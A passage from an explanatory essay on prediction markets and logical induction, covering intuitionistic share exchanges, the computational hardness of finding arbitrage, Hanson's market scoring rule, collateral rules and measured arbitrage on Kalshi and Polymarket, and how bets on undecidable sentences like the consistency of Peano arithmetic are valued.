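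Alice and Bob have to change their trade because intuitionistic logic does not treat "A implies B" as equivalent to "not-A or B". Suppose a share in B now costs 80 cents. Bob buys one and swaps it for a share in the stronger sentence "B, and either A or not-A". He uses a free share in False to split this into a share in "B and A" and a share in "B and not-A". His proof that A implies B makes "B and A" equivalent to A, so he exchanges the first share for one in A and sells it to Alice for 90 cents. She proves A and collects $1. Each of them gains 10 cents.

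One commenter wondered why Bob takes this longer route, since A is stronger than B and he could swap one for the other directly. DaemonicSigil replied that the longer route also leaves Bob with a share in "B and not-A". That share is worthless if A is true, but Bob may not be sure that A is true.

### Shares in "every" and "some"

Intuitionists demand the same kind of evidence for "some" as for "or", so whoever claims that some number has a property must be able to produce one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) turns this into exchange rules. The holder of a share in "some number has property P" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in "P holds for at least one of these numbers". The holder of a share in "every number has property P" must let the other side choose a finite list and exchange the share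 for one in "P holds for all of these numbers". The exchanges stop when a calculation can decide the remaining proposition.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, amounts to the claim that for every number n there is a pair of twin primes above n. The other side picks n = 1,000. The holder answers with 1,019, a calculation confirms that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime, and she receives $1 without proving the conjecture.

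Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the price of a sentence tends to $1 if some program can choose winning answers for its holder against every opposing program. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a program that searches upward from any number n will always find a pair of twin primes, so the price tends to $1 even if no proof ever appears. More complicated sentences can be true even when no program can find the winning answers. Their prices also converge, but the theorem doesn't determine the limit.

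### Which logic follows from riskless trades

All these exchanges have a logic built in. A market with classical rules produces classical probabilities and one with intuitionistic rules does not, so neither helps a reasoner choose between the logics. Demski criticizes logical induction for this in his two market logic posts of November 2025, so the market he proposes there trades goods that can have any value up to $1 instead of sentences. Its market maker accepts any trade that can't lose it money, however prices change, and Demski derives a logic from the trades it accepts.

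If a good H is always worth at least as much as a good G, anyone holding G should be willing to trade it for H. Demski writes this as "G implies H". For example, a ticket that pays if it rains after a cloudy morning implies a ticket that pays if it rains, because the second pays whenever the first does. A dollar represents True, since no good is worth more, and a contract that pays nothing represents False. Not-G is a short sale of G with full collateral, worth $1 minus the value of G. Not-not-G is therefore worth the same as G, whereas intuitionistic logic does not guarantee that the two are equivalent.

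"Or" and "and" each have two natural versions. Let g and h be the values of G and H in dollars.

- The first "or" pays whichever good is worth more, max(g, h), and the first "and" pays whichever is worth less, min(g, h).
- The second "or" pays the two values added together, up to a limit of $1, or min(1, g + h). The second "and" pays only the part of the sum above $1, or max(0, g + h − 1).

| Goods | First "or" | First "and" | Second "or" | Second "and" |
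|---|---|---|---|---|
| G at 70¢, H at 50¢ | 70¢ | 50¢ | $1 | 20¢ |
| G at 70¢, G again | 70¢ | 70¢ | $1 | 40¢ |
| S at 70¢, not-S at 30¢ | 70¢ | 30¢ | $1 | 0 |
| S at $1, not-S at 0 | $1 | 0 | $1 | 0 |

With the first "or", "S or not-S" is worth 70 cents when S is worth 70 cents. Its lowest value is 50 cents, when S and not-S are worth the same, and it reaches $1 only if S is worth exactly 0 or $1. In classical logic it is worth $1 from the start, under the assumption that S will turn out to be either true or false. Demski's market maker has no guarantee of this, so it would risk 30 cents by paying $1 for a contract that is worth 70 cents now and might never be worth more.

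The second "or" restores the law of excluded middle, because the values of S and not-S always add up to $1. But it breaks a rule that seems just as obvious, that "G or G" is the same as G. If G is worth 70 cents, "G or G" is worth $1.

Share splitting is riskless with either version because, in every row of the table, each "or" and its matching "and" add up to the same total as the two goods. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, calls logics with this property additive and shows how to apply Dutch book arguments to them. The market maker can also still redeem S and not-S together for $1, since together they are worth $1 at any price of S. Demski's market therefore keeps the sum at $1 while rejecting the excluded middle for the first "or". In the intuitionistic market, rejecting the excluded middle allows the sum to fall below $1.

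A comment under Demski's second post points out that his logic differs from share splitting in mathematical markets, where a share's price can be anything up to $1 but the share eventually pays either $1 or nothing. For such goods, both kinds of "or" pay $1 if at least one good does, and both kinds of "and" pay $1 only if both goods do, so the two versions agree. Demski sees his logic as one for vague ideas that nobody has made precise yet. He wants to know under what conditions a market comes to treat a good as simply true or false, but leaves the question open.

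## The cost of finding inconsistencies among many bets

Credit and conversion only help a trader who has already found a contradiction in the prices. With two yes-or-no questions, she can check every combination of answers by hand. With n questions there are up to 2^n combinations, so 100 questions give about 1.27 × 10^30. Logical links between the questions rule out some of these combinations, but working out which ones may take as long as checking them all.

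### A certain gain of ten cents

*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives a small example. Let A be "the Nasdaq rises 1 percent by Friday" and B be "the S&P 500 rises 1 percent by Friday". One person offers to sell a share in A for 40 cents, and another offers to sell a share in B for 50 cents. Other people will pay 30 cents for a share in "A and B" and 70 cents for a share in "A or B".

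A trader buys the first two shares for 90 cents and sells the other two short for $1. By the share-splitting identity, the shares she owns pay exactly what she owes on the shares she sold, so she keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Any three of these four prices are coherent, so she can only see the contradiction by looking at all four together.

Doty proves a general version of this in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Suppose a trader buys one list of shares and sells another. She is certain to gain if and only if every probability function P satisfies

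Σ P(sentences sold) + total paid < Σ P(sentences bought) + total received.

In the example, this becomes

P(A and B) + P(A or B) + 0.90 < P(A) + P(B) + 1.00.

The probabilities on the two sides cancel, which leaves 0.90 < 1.00. The theorem holds because the right side minus the left is her expected gain under P. If she gains in every world, her expected gain is positive under every P. Conversely, P may put all its probability on a single world, so the inequality can hold for every P only if she gains in each world.

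### Arbitrage as a MaxSAT problem

Doty's other theorem turns the search for a guaranteed gain into maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), a standard problem in computer science. MaxSAT is the problem of finding the largest number of sentences on a list that can be true together. For the list "A", "not-A", "B", the answer is two.

To apply this to a set of trades, the trader lists the sentences she sold and the negations of the sentences she bought. Every true sentence on this list costs her a dollar, either because she owes it or because a share she bought turned out to be worthless. Her gain in any world is therefore

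total received − total paid + number of shares bought − number of true sentences on the list.

| Case | True sentences on the list | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | "A and B", "A or B" | 10¢ |
| Only A true | "not-B", "A or B" | 10¢ |
| Only B true | "not-A", "A or B" | 10¢ |
| Neither true | "not-A", "not-B" | 10¢ |

At most two of the four sentences can be true at once, so the MaxSAT answer is two and her guaranteed gain is $1.00 − $0.90 + 2 − 2, or 10 cents.

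A trader could give such lists to existing MaxSAT software. Doty suggests using it to find trades that match buyers on one exchange with sellers on another. A similar theorem about the trader's best case would let her check that a planned set of trades isn't certain to lose money. But no known method solves every MaxSAT problem quickly, and Doty notes that people should not expect to check coherence reliably by hand.

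### Matching orders without taking a risk

*Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, 2003) studies the same difficulty from the side of an auctioneer, who receives many orders and wants to fill some of them without risking a loss. Suppose one trader will sell a share in A for 30 cents and another will pay 40 cents for a share in "A and B". The auctioneer can fill both orders, since the share in A covers whatever he owes on "A and B". He keeps 10 cents and receives a dollar if A is true and B is false.

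When sentences are complicated, finding out whether such a match exists can be as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly (in polynomial time). One of the hardest problems in NP is satisfiability, which asks whether a formula is true in at least one world. Nobody has found a fast method for it, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

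Suppose someone offers 50 cents for a share in an arbitrary formula F. If F is true in some world, the auctioneer could lose 50 cents by accepting. He can accept without risk only if F is unsatisfiable, in which case he keeps the 50 cents in every world.

A sensible buyer would not offer 50 cents for a contradiction, so Fortnow and colleagues use two orders in which F is less conspicuous. In one version of this construction, the buyers want shares in these sentences, at 50 cents each:

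- "A and not-B, or else A and F"
- "B and not-A, or else A and F"

If F is a contradiction, the sentences reduce to "A and not-B" and "B and not-A", which cannot both be true. The auctioneer collects $1 and pays out at most $1. If F is satisfiable, A, B and F can all be true, and he would then owe $2. Each order looks reasonable by itself, but he has to solve the satisfiability problem for F to know whether he can fill both without risking a loss.

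The difficulty also depends on whether he may fill an order in part. Fortnow and colleagues give an example with three orders:

- One trader will sell a share in A for 50 cents.
- One will pay 50 cents for a bet on "A and B" that is cancelled and refunded if A and B are both false.
- One will pay 40 cents for a bet on A that is cancelled and refunded if B is true.

If the auctioneer fills all three orders, he loses 10 cents when A and B are both false, and filling any smaller set of whole orders could also lose him money. But if he fills three fifths of each of the first two orders and all of the third, he gains 10 cents when both are false and breaks even in the other three cases.

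Fortnow and colleagues prove four results:

| Number of questions | Auctioneer may fill part of an order | All-or-nothing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Solvable in polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Many | Co-NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

"Few" means that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, so there are few enough worlds to list. If the auctioneer may also fill part of an order, he can use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. If orders are all-or-nothing, he can still list the worlds easily, but he may have to try many combinations of orders. The problem is then NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP.

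With many questions and partial filling, deciding whether a match exists is co-NP-complete, so a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. For m orders, the proof is a list of at most m + 1 worlds that together show every way of filling the orders risks a loss. Finding those worlds may still take a very long time.

The remaining case is probably harder still. To prove that a match exists, the auctioneer would have to choose a set of orders and then show that it does not lose money in any world. Fortnow and colleagues point out that even if he guessed the right set, he would have no easy way to confirm it. The difficulty remains even if every order concerns only three events joined by "and" and all orders have the same price.

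These results describe the worst case, and typical sets of orders may be much easier. Fortnow and colleagues point out that commercial software for Bayesian inference works reasonably well in many applications, even though Bayesian inference in general is harder than any of the problems they study.

Some restricted markets are easy even in the worst case. Suppose a homeowner wants a share that pays $1 if there is a fire, a flood or a theft. One insurer wants a share that pays $1 if there is no fire, another wants one that pays $1 if there is no flood, and a third wants one that pays $1 if there is no theft. If the auctioneer fills all four orders, he owes the insurers $3 if there is no disaster, and owes them $2 and the homeowner $1 if there is one. He owes less if there are more. He can fill the orders without risking a loss whenever their prices add up to at least $3, for example if the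 homeowner pays 12 cents and the insurers pay 97, 96 and 96 cents.

Demski's credit rule runs into the same computational difficulty, because it uses a trader's worst-case value, which is a minimum over all plausible worlds. The difficulty also limits the guarantees of logical induction, which cover only exploitation by efficiently computable traders. For a fixed set of questions, this limit only delays the correction of inconsistent prices, since some trader has the right trade written into its program from the start. But an endless series of ever larger sets may contain contradictions that no single efficient program can keep finding.

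### When bets share few questions

A market maker can often find a trader's worst case without listing every world. Suppose a trader sells one share in "A and B" for 30 cents and one in "C and not-B" for 20 cents. Full collateral would be $2, so she would have to add $1.50 to the 50 cents she received. But the two sentences can't both be true, so she can owe at most $1.

The market maker can consider separately the cases where B is true and where B is false. If B is true, the share in "C and not-B" is worthless, and she owes at most $1 on the other share. If B is false, the same holds with the shares reversed. She has 50 cents from the sales, so her worst-case value is −50 cents and she needs only 50 cents of her own.

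This extends to long chains of questions. Suppose a trader has one bet on each neighboring pair in a chain of 100 questions. The market maker goes along the chain and keeps two running totals: the least money she could have so far if the answer to the latest question is yes, and the least if it is no. Each new bet requires four sums, one for each combination of answers to its two questions. The calculation takes 396 sums instead of one for each of 2^100 worlds.

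The method becomes slow when bets connect many questions. The market maker must then keep a running total for every combination of answers that could still affect a later bet, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional question.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

In a market with many possible sentences, two traders may never want opposite sides of the same bet, or of any combination of bets an auctioneer can find. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule avoids this problem with an automated market maker that buys or sells shares in any sentence at any time. Its prices are always coherent, so there is no arbitrage.

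Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, describe it with a cost function. Let θ_w be the number of shares the market maker has sold that pay $1 if world w turns out to be the real one. The cost function is

C(θ) = b · ln Σ_w e^(θ_w / b),

where b is a fixed amount of money. A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The current price of a share in world w is

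p_w = e^(θ_w / b) / Σ_v e^(θ_v / b).

The prices of the worlds are positive and add up to $1, and the price of a sentence is the sum of the prices of the worlds in which it is true. Sentence prices therefore cannot break the rules of probability. In the earlier example, if A cost 40 cents, B cost 50 and "A and B" cost 30, the market maker would automatically sell "A or B" at 60 cents.

Suppose there are only two worlds, A and not-A, and b is $100. Both shares start at 50 cents. As people buy shares in A, the price rises:

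| Price of A | Shares in A sold | Money collected | Market maker's loss if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60¢ | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 |
| 90¢ | 219.7 | $160.94 | $58.78 |
| 99¢ | 459.5 | $391.20 | $68.31 |

The loss gets closer to $69.31, which is b · ln 2, but never exceeds it. In general, the loss is at most b times the logarithm of the number of worlds. With n yes-or-no questions, this limit is n · b · ln 2, so 100 questions would cost a sponsor at most $6,931, even though the number of worlds doubles with every question. A larger b makes prices move less with each trade but raises the possible loss.

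The sponsor can afford to fund the market maker, but computing the prices may take too long. To price a sentence, the market maker has to add up the prices of all worlds in which it is true. At the start every world has the same price, so the price of a sentence is the fraction of worlds that make it true. Quoting an exact price for a complicated formula then requires counting the worlds that satisfy it, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. Computer scientists call counting problems of this kind #P-hard, and Dudík and colleagues cite a proof that pricing under Hanson's rule is #P-hard.

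The rule therefore eliminates contradictions among prices, which may be hard to find in an ordinary market. But a price may now be hard to compute, whereas anyone can read the prices in an ordinary market.

### Bets on intervals

A market can avoid this by limiting what people may bet on. Carnegie Mellon University used Hanson's rule to forecast when its new computer science building would open. The market had 365 outcomes, one for each day of a year, and traders could bet on any range of dates. A computer can easily add up 365 terms for every trade.

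Dudík and colleagues wanted to let traders choose much finer ranges. Their main example is the opening value of the S&P 500 index on a future date. If the market distinguishes every cent up to $5,242.87, it has 524,288 outcomes, and an ordinary implementation adds up that many terms to compute each price.

Their first design stores partial results in a tree. The top node represents the whole range and each node below it represents part of the interval above. A node z records s_z, the number of shares sold on its whole interval, and a partial sum, S_z. For a node with two branches, this sum is

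S_z = e^(s_z / b) · (S_left + S_right).

To price a bet that the index will open at or above a given value, the market maker follows one path down the tree to that value. Wherever the path turns left, every outcome in the right branch is above the value, so the market maker uses that branch's stored sum instead of visiting each outcome. The price of an interval is the price of "at or above the lower end" minus the price of "at or above the upper end". Even with half a million outcomes, pricing each end takes at most a few dozen steps.

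The design reproduces Hanson's prices exactly, but only because traders cannot combine the index with other questions. A bet that both the index will rise and a certain bill will pass doesn't correspond to an interval, so this market cannot offer it.

### Removing arbitrage one link at a time

The second design of Dudík and colleagues allows contradictions and then removes them. It runs several markets side by side, some on wide intervals and others on narrow ones. For example, one market might cover the two halves of a range and another its four quarters. Each market uses Hanson's rule, so its own prices are coherent, but they may be inconsistent with prices in another market.

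Suppose b is $100 in both markets, and a trader buys 69.3 shares in the lowest quarter for $22.31. The price of that quarter rises from 25 to 40 cents, and the price of the next one falls from 25 to 20. The two quarters now cost 60 cents together, while the half they make up still costs 50.

The market maker can correct this by buying shares in the half and selling the same number in each of the two quarters, at its own quoted prices. The payouts on these shares cancel out however the bets settle. After about 20 shares of each, the price of the half and the combined price of the quarters meet at 55 cents. The trades bring in $1.02, which the market maker gives to the trader, so her purchase costs $21.30 instead of $22.31. The method comes from earlier work by Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock.

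In this interval market, a market maker can remove all arbitrage by removing the contradictions on a certain list of links between levels, and the calculation for each trade is fast. In a market on arbitrary sentences, it could use the same method on any known links, but the prices might still be inconsistent in ways that no one had listed.

Running separate markets also limits the sponsor's loss. In a single market, finer intervals add outcomes and so increase the possible loss. With separate markets, the sponsor can lose at most k · b_k · ln 2 on the market with 2^k intervals, where b_k is that market's value of b. If b_k shrinks quickly enough at finer levels, the total loss stays bounded however fine the intervals become.

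### Collateral on real exchanges

Commercial prediction exchanges mostly list separate contracts instead of allowing bets on arbitrary sentences. A few simple logical links connect these contracts. For example, only one candidate can win an election, and a number above 2 million is also above 1 million. An exchange that records such links can require less collateral from traders.

Kalshi, a US exchange, applies the worst-case rule to bets on one event and calls this collateral return. Its help page describes a trader who buys one No share on Hillary Clinton and one on John Kerry, for $1.30 in total, in a market where at most one of them can be confirmed. At least one share must pay $1, so the most she can lose is 30 cents, and the exchange takes only that amount from her available funds.

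According to another Kalshi page, traders can access such guaranteed payouts as soon as they enter the positions. The exchange also nets a Yes share against a No share on the same question, similar to redeeming a pair for $1 under the direct rule.

Kalshi also offers collateral return on nested thresholds. Its example is the number of passengers at US airport security checks. If a trader holds Yes on "above 1 million" and No on "above 2 million", at least one of the two is always right, so the pair pays at least $1. A trader would buy the same kind of pair to exploit prices that violate P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B.

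Polymarket, another exchange, normally requires full collateral from short sellers on its platform with dollar accounts. In an example from its documents, a trader with $5 sells a share short for 70 cents. She then has $5.70, but the exchange locks $1 until settlement, so she can spend $4.70.

For mutually exclusive outcomes, Polymarket releases part of this money. In the documents' example, a trader would lose $8,000 if candidate A won and gain $8,000 if candidate B won. The exchange requires $9,000 in margin instead of $10,000, which is still more than she can lose. She may use the released $1,000 to bet on other events, but not to increase her position in the same event. This restriction blocks the repeated purchases that a trader in Demski's ideal market could use to turn a small price gap into a large amount of credit.

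### Measured arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket's completed trades are recorded on a blockchain, where anyone can examine them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to study 17,218 questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About half stood alone, and the rest belonged to 1,578 groups in which exactly one answer could be Yes.

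They first looked for moments when related prices did not add up to $1. They used average trade prices, ignored gaps below 5 cents, and left out questions whose outcome already seemed nearly certain. By this measure, 7,051 single questions and 662 groups of questions offered arbitrage at least once.

Contradictions between separately listed markets were harder to find. Comparing every combination of answers would have taken too long, so Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and closing date. They reduced large groups of outcomes to the four most heavily traded plus "any other". They then used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to list the combinations of answers that could occur together.

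For the US election of November 2024, the model classified 1,576 of 46,360 pairs of markets as dependent. An automatic check of its answers left 374 pairs, and a manual check left 13. Many false positives involved weaker connections, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the election. The model also sometimes confused the popular vote with the electoral college. These errors come from one fairly small model, so they are a poor guide to what current models could do.

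To estimate how much traders earned, Saguillo and colleagues grouped the purchases and sales that each account made within about an hour and looked for combinations with a guaranteed profit. They put the total at $39.6 million.

| Type of trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No on one question for less than $1 | $5.90 million |
| Selling Yes and No on one question for more than $1 | $4.68 million |
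| Buying the Yes shares in a group | $11.09 million |
| Buying the No shares in a group | $17.31 million |
| Selling Yes or No shares in a group | $0.62 million |
| Trading between separate but linked markets | $0.10 million |

Linked markets account for about a quarter of one percent of the profit. This fits the idea that people find it harder to exploit contradictions that require logical reasoning. However, the study confirmed only 13 pairs of linked markets, and the opportunities mostly arose when few shares were available, so the profit may be small because there was little to gain.

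The total also depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. If a trader buys Yes on one candidate, then changes her mind half an hour later and buys Yes on another, this method could count her purchases as arbitrage even though she may not have planned a riskless trade. Saguillo and colleagues also counted trades that left out very unlikely outcomes, which makes them slightly risky. A trader also has to place several orders, and some may fail after others have gone through.

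Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, use much stricter criteria. They count a profit only if the trader converted shares within about ten seconds of buying or creating them, or assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes. For the period the earlier study covered, they find $291,424 in profit, less than one percent of that study's total.

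They also exclude trades in Yes and No on a single question, which made up $10.6 million of the earlier estimate. Polymarket treats an order to buy Yes at 60 cents as an order to sell No at 40, so the two prices come from the same list of orders. Gebele and colleagues checked 308 million messages from one week and found that the two sides matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the data feed. The strict method probably misses traders who work slowly, and the broad one includes trades that were never meant as arbitrage. The actual profit may therefore be between the two figures.

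### When only one side can be converted

A rule on Polymarket's blockchain platform allows a more direct test of how early payment affects inconsistent prices. Since November 2023, traders have been able to convert No shares in a group, but not Yes shares.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. A No share on A and a No share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins, and $2 if C wins. They are therefore worth the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes share on C, and the platform lets traders make this exchange immediately. In general, one No share on each of k candidates converts into k − 1 dollars and a Yes share on each of the others.

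If the two No shares cost 55 and 60 cents and a Yes share on C sells for 20 cents, a trader pays $1.15 and gets back $1.20 within seconds, so she can repeat the trade with the same money. She can also profit by buying all three Yes shares if they cost only 95 cents together, but the platform won't redeem the set for $1 right away. She has to hold it until the election is decided, like a trader in a betting market.

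Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the available orders in sampled hours between mid-April and mid-May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which inconsistent prices favored buying Yes shares, which the conversion rule does not cover, and 36 in which they favored buying No shares. In data from before the rule existed, the two sides had similar numbers of episodes.

The comparison supports the view that traders correct prices more reliably when they don't have to wait for settlement. But it is observational, and the older data come from a different trading system with much less activity. The durations are also inconclusive. The median episode lasted 16 seconds on the Yes side and 8 on the No side, but only five No episodes had a known start and end. Another 366 episodes across both sides lasted at least 50 minutes, too long to time within the sampled hours.

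For events listed up to the end of 2025, Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.086 million of traders' profit to the conversion and only $32,283 to complete sets held for settlement. They exclude 75 conversions that three accounts made on one evening in December 2025, which brought in an estimated $381,748 within seven minutes and looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage. The median profit on ordinary conversions was about $1 until July 2024 and had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026.

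Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype that converts Yes shares into No shares. It needs little extra computation, but it would be unsafe with Polymarket's present lists of outcomes. Some lists contain placeholders that cannot win because no candidate was ever assigned to them. A No share on such a placeholder is certain to pay $1, so a converter that gave these shares away would create money from nothing. The exchange would have to establish exactly which outcomes are still possible before it could convert safely in this direction.

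## Bets on sentences that are never decided

A complete set of Yes shares in a Polymarket election market pays out after the election ends, but a bet on an undecidable sentence has no settlement date. Let C be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove C if C is true. It also cannot refute C unless it proves something false. C and not-C will therefore never appear in a deductive process that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, so bets on them will never be settled.

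### What someone else will pay

Demski used this sentence as an example in his exchange with Bunthut. He wrote that the only payoff from a share in C is its later sale price. If the market closes all bets overnight, a trader who buys a share for 50 cents and finds the price at 53 the next morning has made 3 cents without any proof.

Bunthut replied that there may be no definite resale price. Suppose Alice owns shares in C and won't sell them for less than 60 cents, while Bob won't pay more than 40. No proof will ever show that either of them is wrong, so they may disagree forever. Between 40 and 60 cents, Alice won't sell and Bob won't buy, so any price in that range is compatible with supply and demand.

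The closing price still matters to traders. Suppose Alice paid 60 cents for a share, Bob sold one short for 40, and the market maker closes both bets at a price it announces. Alice loses 1 cent and Bob loses 19 if that price is 59 cents, but these losses are swapped if it is 41 cents.

Demski answered that the market maker sets the price where purchases and sales balance. Bunthut pointed out that many prices may do this. Suppose Alice buys ten shares at any price below 60 cents and sells ten at any price above it, and Bob does the same around 40 cents. At every price between 40 and 60 cents, Alice buys ten shares and Bob sells ten, so purchases and sales balance. Most of these prices still balance with continuous trading strategies if Alice and Bob switch gradually from buying to selling within a cent or so of their limits.

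A third trader whose orders change more gradually with price can determine the market price. If she buys (50 − p)/10 shares at a price of p cents, the orders balance only at 50 cents, even though she buys or sells at most one share at prices between 40 and 60 cents. Bunthut wasn't sure that the problem was significant, but found it worrying that prices depend on how people trade as well as on what they believe. A trader's initial wealth is supposed to represent the reasoner's confidence in that trader's ideas about mathematics, but it is unclear what it would mean to have confidence in how her orders vary with price.

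### Bubbles without a last day

Bunthut also doubted that the usual argument against market bubbles applies here. Suppose everyone knows that a share will pay 50 cents on day 100. On day 99, nobody will pay more than 50 cents for it. Buyers on day 98 know this, so they won't pay more either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The price can't be 80 cents on any day, because the last buyer would lose money.

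C is never decided, so there is no day 100 on which bets on it are settled. A trader can pay 80 cents today because she expects to get 80 cents tomorrow, and tomorrow's buyer can reason the same way. Bunthut called this a vague intuition, and suspected that such arguments fail for a reasoner who is part of the world, because they rely on evaluating everything from a point after the world has ended.

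Logical induction prevents some bubbles even without a last day, because a trader can profit from endless price swings just by buying and reselling. The price of C must therefore converge. But it could converge to 80 cents when most people would call 50 more reasonable, and it would never be corrected because C is never proved or disproved.

One way to replace the last day is to end the market at random. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may stop after any forecast and pays all but a few participants according to the final one. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who says p, when the reference forecast is r, receives

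r · ln p + (1 − r) · ln(1 − p).

This number is negative, but a fixed fee can make up for that. If r is 0.8, she gets −0.50 for reporting 0.8, −0.69 for reporting 0.5 and −0.64 for reporting 0.95. She doesn't know r in advance, so she should report her expected value of r. If the reference forecaster knows everything she knows and more, that value is her own probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues therefore use a better-informed forecaster as a substitute for the truth. The choice of this reference forecaster matters a great deal, because if they copied the forecaster being scored, r would equal p, and she would do best by claiming to be certain.

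### Why the pair is still worth a dollar

In *Logical Induction*, the value of a share in C depends neither on a proof nor on a buyer. Garrabrant and colleagues count it as $1 in plausible worlds where C is true and as nothing in the others. Since both kinds of world stay plausible forever, the three ways of valuing a share give different results:

| Rule | Share in C | Share in not-C | The pair |
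|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only on proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth its resale price | Tomorrow's price of C | Tomorrow's price of not-C | Sum of the two prices |
| Valued in each plausible world | $1 or 0 | 0 or $1 | $1 |

Under the first rule, the market would forecast whether Peano arithmetic proves C, and the prices of C and not-C should both fall to zero. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir makes this point in a forum post, *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*. He describes the market maker in logical induction as always willing to exchange C and not-C together for $1. The algorithm never makes this exchange, but its accounts have the same effect, so the two prices still come to add up to $1.

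The criterion also keeps each price strictly between zero and $1 in the limit, since Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes C. Not-C states that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If C is true, a calculation can rule out any particular number, and the price of the claim about that number falls to zero. But the price of not-C stays above zero in the limit. Standard probability theory would not allow this, because the probability that some number encodes such a proof must equal the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers does, as n grows.

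Logical induction does partly relate claims about single numbers to claims about "some number", so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh go too far when they object that it tells us nothing about how the two are related. The deductive process publishes sentences such as "if 7 has the property, some number has it", and prices eventually become consistent with them. The link from infinitely many single cases to the general claim is missing.

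### Two definitions of exploitation

Demski prefers to measure a trader's success by her actual wealth. Suppose she buys x_i shares in A on day i and the market closes every bet the next morning. Her profit by day n is then

Σ x_i · (P_{i+1}(A) − P_i(A)), summed over the days before n.

*Logical Induction* uses W(A) instead of the next day's price, so a trader's profit depends on the world W. Under Demski's definition, a trader exploits the market if her actual wealth has no upper bound, even if it falls between ever higher peaks. *Logical Induction*, by contrast, requires unlimited gains only in some plausible world.

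The two can disagree when A is undecidable:

| Prices | Trader's strategy | Result in plausible worlds | Result at resale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves between 40¢ and 60¢ forever | Buys one share low, sells it high | Unlimited gain in all of them | Unlimited gain |
| A starts at 50¢ and halves every day | Holds one more share each day | Unlimited gain where A is true | Loses almost $1 |
| A stays at 60¢ and not-A at 30¢ | Buys one pair a day | Unlimited gain in all of them | No gain |

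Demski concedes that the paper's definition sets a stricter standard for prices, but the extra behavior it forbids doesn't seem particularly irrational to him. He sees a reason to avoid actually losing unlimited money, but no reason to avoid losing it in a hypothetical world where some undecidable sentences turn out a certain way.

Constant prices are a good case for his view. Since they never change, every share resells for what it cost, and nobody can profit by resale. The trader who exploits constant coherent prices under the paper's definition bets on an endless string of zeros and ones. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* adds that no program can print a string on which she wins without limit. If one could, the limiting prices of all the string's beginnings would stay above some fixed positive amount, which would cap her gains. The post suggests it may be unreasonable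 to demand protection in worlds that nobody can name.

The last row of the table is harder to defend. Prices of 60 cents for A and 30 cents for not-A contradict each other, yet if they never move, they pass a test based only on resale. Demski's credit rule would correct them if bets stayed open, but that correction wouldn't come from his definition of exploitation.

None of these price patterns can arise in the logical induction algorithm. Demski has an unpublished proof that the two definitions agree for this algorithm and for other "reasonable" logical inductors. The intuition is that a market maker who doesn't know the future can't tell which plausible world is the real one, and so can only be safe from unlimited losses in the real world by being safe in every plausible world. Because the proof is unpublished, nobody else can check how much "reasonable" excludes.

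Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on a related result, also unpublished. According to it, a pricing method that meets a weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. Constant prices can meet the weaker criterion for one particular list of theorems, but choosing them requires knowing the list in advance.

### A tower of undecidable questions

The endless towers of undecidable sentences that worried Bunthut are common. Let C be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", let U_1 be "C is undecidable in Peano arithmetic", let U_2 be "U_1 is undecidable in Peano arithmetic", and so on. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory with an undecidable sentence must be consistent. Each U_k therefore implies C, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication. If it also proved any U_k, it would prove C, which Gödel's theorem rules out. As long as Peano arithmetic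 proves nothing false, it can't refute any U_k either, because all of them are true. The same construction works starting from any other undecidable sentence.

The tower causes no trouble for prices. Neither Demski's credit rule nor the logical induction algorithm checks whether a sentence is decidable. Each U_k is, like many other sentences, true in some plausible worlds and false in others. Its price converges to a limit between zero and $1 that is no higher than C. In the limit, the prices of U_k and its negation add up to $1. The published theorems cover all of these sentences, and nobody in the exchange described a concrete failure.

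The tower would matter to someone lending real money, who might refuse credit for bets on sentences she knows to be undecidable. If she relies on Peano arithmetic for this knowledge, she can never exclude any sentence. A stronger theory could prove that some sentences are undecidable in Peano arithmetic, but it couldn't prove that any sentence is undecidable in the stronger theory itself. Even so, her losses come from the lowest level of the tower. If she lends a trader 90 cents to buy C and not-C, no payout will ever repay the loan, whatever anyone knows about U_1.

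### Paying without a proof

Pallavi Sudhir wants a market that doesn't depend on a formal theory. In logical induction, the deductive process determines which sentences count as true, so the market can't be used to explain why anyone should trust the theory behind that process. He would like the explanation to be that logic makes a lot of money on the market.

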